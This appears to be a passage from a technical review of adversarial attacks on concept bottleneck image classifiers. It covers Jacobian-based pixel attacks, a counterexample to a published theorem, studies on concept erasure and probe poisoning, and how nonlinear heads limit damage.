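The encoder's Jacobian, J, is a table of slopes with one row per concept and one column per pixel. Each entry is the rate at which a concept rises as a pixel gets brighter. A small change η to the image changes the concepts by about Jη, so it changes the head's margin by about

∇m · Jη = (Jᵀ∇m) · η

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The vector Jᵀ∇m is the margin's gradient with respect to the pixels, and the formula for linear heads applies to it as before. To first order, the smallest pixel change that makes the two classes tie points along Jᵀ∇m and has length

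|m₀| / ‖Jᵀ∇m‖

The hawk at (0.9, 0.2, 0.6) has a margin of −0.9 and a gradient of (−2, 1, 2). Suppose the image has three pixels, in arbitrary units, and each affects one concept. Changing a pixel by 1 moves "curved beak" or "long tail" by 0.1, but "striped wings" by 0.5. Then Jᵀ∇m is (−0.2, 0.5, 0.2), and the smallest pixel change that brings the margin to zero has length 1.57. It raises "striped wings" by 0.68 and moves "curved beak" and "long tail" by only 0.05 each.

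In concept space, this attack has length 0.69, more than twice the minimum of 0.3. But the smallest concept-space attack, (−0.2, 0.1, 0.2), would need a pixel change of 2.8. The stripes have the smallest weight, but the image attack works mainly through them because they are the easiest concept to change.

The first-order estimate can be far off when the encoder is confident. A sigmoid is nearly flat close to 0 and 1 but steeper in between, so the estimate made at a concept value of 0.99 is too high for the pixel change needed to bring the concept down to 0.5. If the logit changes at a steady rate, it is too high by a factor of almost 11. A model with a linear head is therefore still nonlinear in the pixels, and an image attacker usually has to take many small steps.

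### Why a longer concept change can need fewer pixels

Sridhar's paper contains a valid bound on the size of an image attack. Sridhar assumes that the encoder has a Lipschitz constant L, which means that the concepts never change by more than L times the size of the pixel change. It follows that

size of pixel change ≥ size of concept change / L

The bound holds for any head. If no concept change shorter than 0.3 fools the head and L is 10, then no pixel change shorter than 0.03 can fool the whole model. For a nonlinear head, the 0.3 must be a true minimum, not the linear estimate. Sridhar doesn't report L for any model, so we can't use the bound to calculate a pixel distance for the birds.

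Sridhar then states a stronger theorem, whose only further assumption is that J has full rank. According to the theorem, the longer of any two concept changes always needs a larger pixel change, and the gap between the pixel changes is at least 1/L times the gap between the concept changes.

A two-pixel encoder is a counterexample to the theorem. Let J = diag(1, 0.1), so the first pixel moves the first concept at a rate of 1 and the second pixel moves the second concept at a rate of 0.1. This J has full rank, and L is 1. The concept change (0, 0.5) requires a pixel change of 5, while the longer concept change (1, 0) requires a pixel change of only 1. Under the theorem, the pixel change for the longer concept change should be larger by at least 0.5, but it is smaller by 4.

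Both changes satisfy the Lipschitz bound. The theorem is wrong because the difference between two lower bounds is not necessarily a lower bound on the difference between the quantities they bound. Sridhar proves the Lipschitz bound but not the theorem.

Sridhar uses the theorem to argue that defences in concept space, such as SPECTRA, also protect against image attacks. But with the same J, a defence in concept space could make image attacks easier. Suppose a head relies only on the second concept and its boundary is 0.5 away, so an image attacker needs a pixel change of 5. If the defence makes the head rely only on the first concept, with a boundary 1 away, the distance in concept space doubles, but the pixel change needed falls from 5 to 1.

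A weaker version of the theorem holds for an encoder that is close to linear. The longer of two concept changes always needs a larger pixel change if it is longer by a factor greater than the ratio of J's largest to smallest singular values (the most and the least that J stretches any direction). In the example, the singular values have a ratio of 10 and the second concept change is only twice as long as the first, so the condition is not met.

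Sridhar's evidence from images consists of two photographs. A gradient attack changed the undefended model's prediction for a black-footed albatross to "least auklet", and random noise changed its prediction for a sooty albatross to "Laysan albatross". The model trained with SPECTRA kept its prediction both times. Each example shows a single altered photograph for both models, so Sridhar may have computed the gradient attack on the undefended model only. If so, the attack failed to transfer, but one computed for the defended model might have worked.

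### Two heads on the same encoder

An encoder can make two very different heads vulnerable to the same image. Suppose a linear surrogate has the gradient (1, 1), a nonlinear head has the gradient (1, −1) at the starting point, and both margins are −0.5. The gradient alignment is then 0. The smallest concept-space attack on the surrogate raises both concepts by 0.25, which doesn't change the nonlinear head's margin to first order.

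With J = diag(1, 0.1), the pixel gradients are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and their alignment is 0.98. The smallest image attack on the surrogate raises the first concept by 0.495 and the second by only 0.005. The heads differ only in how they respond to the second concept, so the attack also raises the nonlinear head's margin by 0.49, again to first order. A pixel change just over 2% larger would fool both heads.

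The same encoder can also prevent transfer. Suppose the two heads' gradients are (0.3, 1) and (−0.3, 1). Their alignment in concept space is 0.83, because both have the same large component for the second concept. But their alignment in pixel space is −0.8, because the attack mainly changes the first concept, for which the gradients have opposite signs.

These examples use an invented encoder and are not measurements. For a real CBM, a researcher could compute the gradients of both heads, first with respect to the concepts and then with respect to the pixels, and compare how closely the two heads' gradients align in each case. If they aligned much more closely for pixels, a test in concept space would underestimate the danger from image attacks.

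An attacker with access to the encoder may not need a surrogate head. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) alter images to disrupt a public model's internal features as much as possible, then measure the effect on several tasks that use those features. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) proposes a defence against attackers who have only the public encoder and want to fool any classifier built on it, even after further training. In these attacks, any wrong answer is a success, but making a head predict a particular class would usually require some knowledge of that head.

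If the surrogate and the target have different encoders, the encoders' Jacobians also differ, so even identical heads could have orthogonal pixel gradients. Sridhar's unexplained 73% transfer rate may come from such a difference in encoders.

### How easily images can change concepts

In 2022, Sinha and colleagues reported the first systematic experiments on this, changing the concepts in three kinds of CBM while keeping the predicted class the same. They used photographs of birds, x-rays of knees, and handwritten digits with 12 concepts (ten for the digit, one for curved lines and one for straight lines). They tested 500 images from each dataset, leaving out images that were misclassified or had badly predicted concepts.

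The erasure attack is meant to remove one concept at a time. For birds and digits, it succeeds if the concept's value falls below 0.5. For knees, where the concepts are continuous, it succeeds if the value changes by more than 2. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| Model and attack | Digits | Birds | Knees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model, attack that ignores concepts | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Joint model | 67% | 66% | 62% |
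| Sequential model | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Defended model | 18% | 23% | 1% |

The baseline attack, which ignores concepts, almost never removed a concept, so the high rates in the second row depend on the direction of the pixel change, not only on its size. Concepts were easier to erase in joint models than in sequential ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest that joint training creates spurious links between concepts and classes that attackers can exploit.

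The introduction attack adds concepts that were absent. On the joint bird model, it added about a third as many concepts as the model had originally predicted, and 92% of the original ones remained. On digits, it added more concepts than there were originally.

The confounding attack adds and removes concepts at once. On the joint bird model, the concept lists before and after the attack had a Jaccard similarity of 0.20, so a fifth of the concepts on either list were on both. The similarity was 0.51 for the attack that ignores concepts.

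The attack could change each pixel of the bird photographs by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than six times the limit of 8/255 that is common in image attacks. Raising the limit to 0.4 increased the erasure rate to 99%. However, the reported settings are not fully consistent, because 1,000 steps of 0.0001 can change a pixel by at most 0.1, which is less than either limit. The exact relation between the size of the attack and its success is therefore uncertain.

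The defence trains the encoder on images altered to make it predict the wrong concepts. This made the concepts much harder to erase, but the classification error on birds rose to 28%, from 19% for the joint model.

The knee model's head is a three-layer MLP, while the bird and digit models' heads have a single layer. The joint models had similar erasure rates on all three datasets, so a nonlinear head didn't obviously protect the concepts. But the datasets and the definitions of success differ, and the attacks were designed to leave the prediction unchanged. The experiment shows that an attacker can change many individual concepts through the image, which is necessary for most concept-based attacks. It doesn't show that the attacker can produce the particular combination of concept values required by an attack computed for a linear head, or that this combination would fool the MLP.

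Chen and Zhao cite a 2024 study by Rasheed and colleagues, which found that CBMs resist attacks on the predicted class better than ordinary networks do. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that this comparison depends on what the attacker changes, but they warn that their tests with an image generator don't replace tests on pixels.

### Attacks on linear concept probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that detects a concept in an existing network's internal representations. Researchers collect a few dozen images of the concept, such as striped textures, and train the probe to separate the network's representations of these images from those of other images. The probe's weight vector then points in the direction of "striped" in the representation space. Some post-hoc CBMs build their concept layer from such vectors.

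In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2023) attacked the example images used to train a probe. They changed each pixel of the striped examples by at most 8/255 to move the images' representations towards the average representation of 1,000 unrelated images. A probe trained on the altered examples points in the wrong direction, although the network and the images it later classifies are unchanged.

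The attack was computed without using any particular explanation method, then tested on two. The first, TCAV, uses the probe to estimate how much a concept contributes to a class. After the attack, "scaly" seemed much less important for recognising snakes, although the effect varied between layers and species. A targeted version made "corgi" seem important for recognising honeycombs.

The second method, faceted feature visualization, generates pictures of what activates a unit in the network and uses the probe to steer them towards a concept. Two runs with clean examples produced pictures that differed by 0.26 on a standard measure of visual distance. Pictures made with the attacked examples differed from the two clean runs by 1.39 and 1.34. But adding random noise alone to the examples produced differences of 1.21 and 1.14, so most of the apparent transfer between methods could come from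 the probe's sensitivity to any disturbance.

Brown and Kvinge also computed the attack on one network, InceptionV1, and used the altered images to train probes in two others. The importance of stripes for recognising zebras fell significantly in all the tested layers of MobileNetV2, and in all but one of the tested blocks of a Vision Transformer, which has a very different architecture. Brown and Kvinge call this transferability moderate. They tested only one concept and one class, and they measured changes in an explanation, not in a prediction.

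For CBMs, the result suggests that image changes aimed at a linear detector of a concept can transfer to a different encoder. An attacker would still have to make the shifted concepts produce a wrong class. The attack happens before the probe is trained, while the other image attacks in this section alter the input to a trained model.

### Moving along a few directions inside a network

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, studied how ordinary image attacks change a network's internal representation. They took 50 images from each of eight classes, such as "taxi", "zebra" and "banana", and used three gradient-based attacks on five networks to push each image toward each of the other seven classes, which produced 42,000 attacked images.

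The attacks changed the representations only slightly in the early layers but much more in the deep layers. In the last layers of two networks, the cosine similarity between the original and attacked representations fell to almost 0.2. A small change in the pixels can therefore cause a large change in the features an encoder uses to predict concepts.

Mikriukov and colleagues then subtracted each original representation from its attacked version and looked for common directions in the differences. In the deep layers they chose, 1.3% to 11.5% of the possible directions accounted for half of the variation. Accounting for 90% of it took 12.1% to 58.3% of the directions, so most of the attacks weren't confined to a handful of directions.

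A few directions were nevertheless enough to change the prediction. Mikriukov and colleagues used a different method to extract three directions for each attack, then moved the original representation along each direction separately. At least one direction always raised the network's confidence in the target class and lowered its confidence in the original class, though more slowly than the complete attack did. Another often raised confidence in the original class instead.

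In most of these networks, the layers after the chosen point are nonlinear, so they play a role similar to a nonlinear head. The result supports the idea that moving in a straight line can fool such a head. But with some attacks that place a visible patch on the image, confidence in the target class fell again when the movement continued past the original attack.

The directions depended mostly on the target class. In one network, attacks that made it classify vehicles, animals and fruit as taxis had similar directions. This resembles the class-average shift that Tramèr and colleagues tested.

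The evidence that attacks computed on a linear model also fool nonlinear ones is indirect. Mikriukov and colleagues extracted their directions from attacks that had already succeeded on the same nonlinear network, not from a linear surrogate. They also edited the representation directly, and there may be no image that produces those exact values. They call the directions "concepts", but a program found them automatically, so they may not mean anything to a person.

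*Attack logics, not outputs* (2026) notes that earlier attacks on concept-based explanations dealt with concepts in isolation. It proposes an image attack on the relation between a network's concepts and its predictions. That relation is closer to what someone attacking a CBM needs to control.

### A head that cannot magnify the attack

A nonlinear head can limit the damage from an image attack. The probabilistic circuit that Chen and Zhao studied in 2025, for example, averages class probabilities over combinations of attributes, and averaging can't magnify a change. If the encoder treats the attributes as independent given the image, then

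change in class probabilities ≤ change in combination probabilities ≤ sum of the changes for each attribute

Each change here is a total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If an image attack shifts 0.1 of the probability for one attribute and leaves the others unchanged, the circuit's class probabilities shift by at most 0.1, and a class that leads by more than 0.2 keeps its lead. A linear head has no such guarantee, because with large enough weights a shift of 0.1 in one concept can overcome any margin. An image attack that fools a linear head through a small shift in the concepts may therefore fail on the circuit, even if both use the same encoder.

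Chen and Zhao conclude that the model's robustness depends only on its encoder. Their theorem does not establish this, because it gives only an upper limit on the damage. In their test on sums of five digits, described earlier, the original circuit head (NPC) was much easier to fool than RNPC, although both used the same encoder. Under the strongest attack, the encoder almost always misread the attacked digit, so the theorem no longer ruled out a wrong class. The outcome then depended on how the head combined the digits.

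The gap also appeared when Chen and Zhao limited the Euclidean length of the pixel change to 11 instead of limiting each pixel separately. NPC's accuracy fell below 60%, while RNPC's stayed above 80%.

RNPC was up to 37 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative when the attack targeted two of the five digits, the number of errors RNPC is designed to tolerate. Its lead tended to shrink when the attack targeted more digits.

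Making the head more tolerant of errors eventually makes it useless. When Chen and Zhao set RNPC to tolerate errors in all five digits, its accuracy was 29.9% with or without an attack, because the prediction no longer depended on the image.

They also state that linear heads make ordinary CBMs less robust, citing Sinha and colleagues. But Sinha and colleagues used attacks that kept the class fixed, and didn't compare different heads on the same encoder.

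### When one concept drags others along

Chen and Zhao found that an attack on one attribute of a traffic sign often damaged the others, an effect they call attack propagation. Every diamond-shaped sign in their data is white, so the encoder may use the shape to recognise the colour. If so, the Jacobian's rows for "diamond" and "white" are similar, and most pixel changes that affect one concept also affect the other.

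This makes it harder for an image attacker to produce an exact concept change. If the attack on a linear head requires a different colour but the same shape, the attacker has to find a pixel change that alters the colour without altering the shape, and that may require a much larger change to the image. A targeted attack could therefore fail even if the same concept change would work when made directly in concept space.

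Untargeted attacks could be more likely to transfer if attacking one attribute also causes errors in others. If a linear head relies on the colour and a nonlinear head relies on the shape, an attack aimed only at the colour may still fool both by also changing the predicted shape. RNPC's advantage over NPC disappeared on the traffic signs, probably because attacks on one attribute caused more errors than RNPC could tolerate.

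Chen and Zhao reduced the effect by training the encoder on images in which they had attacked one randomly chosen attribute at a time. Attacks on one attribute then did much less damage to the others, and both NPC and RNPC became more robust.
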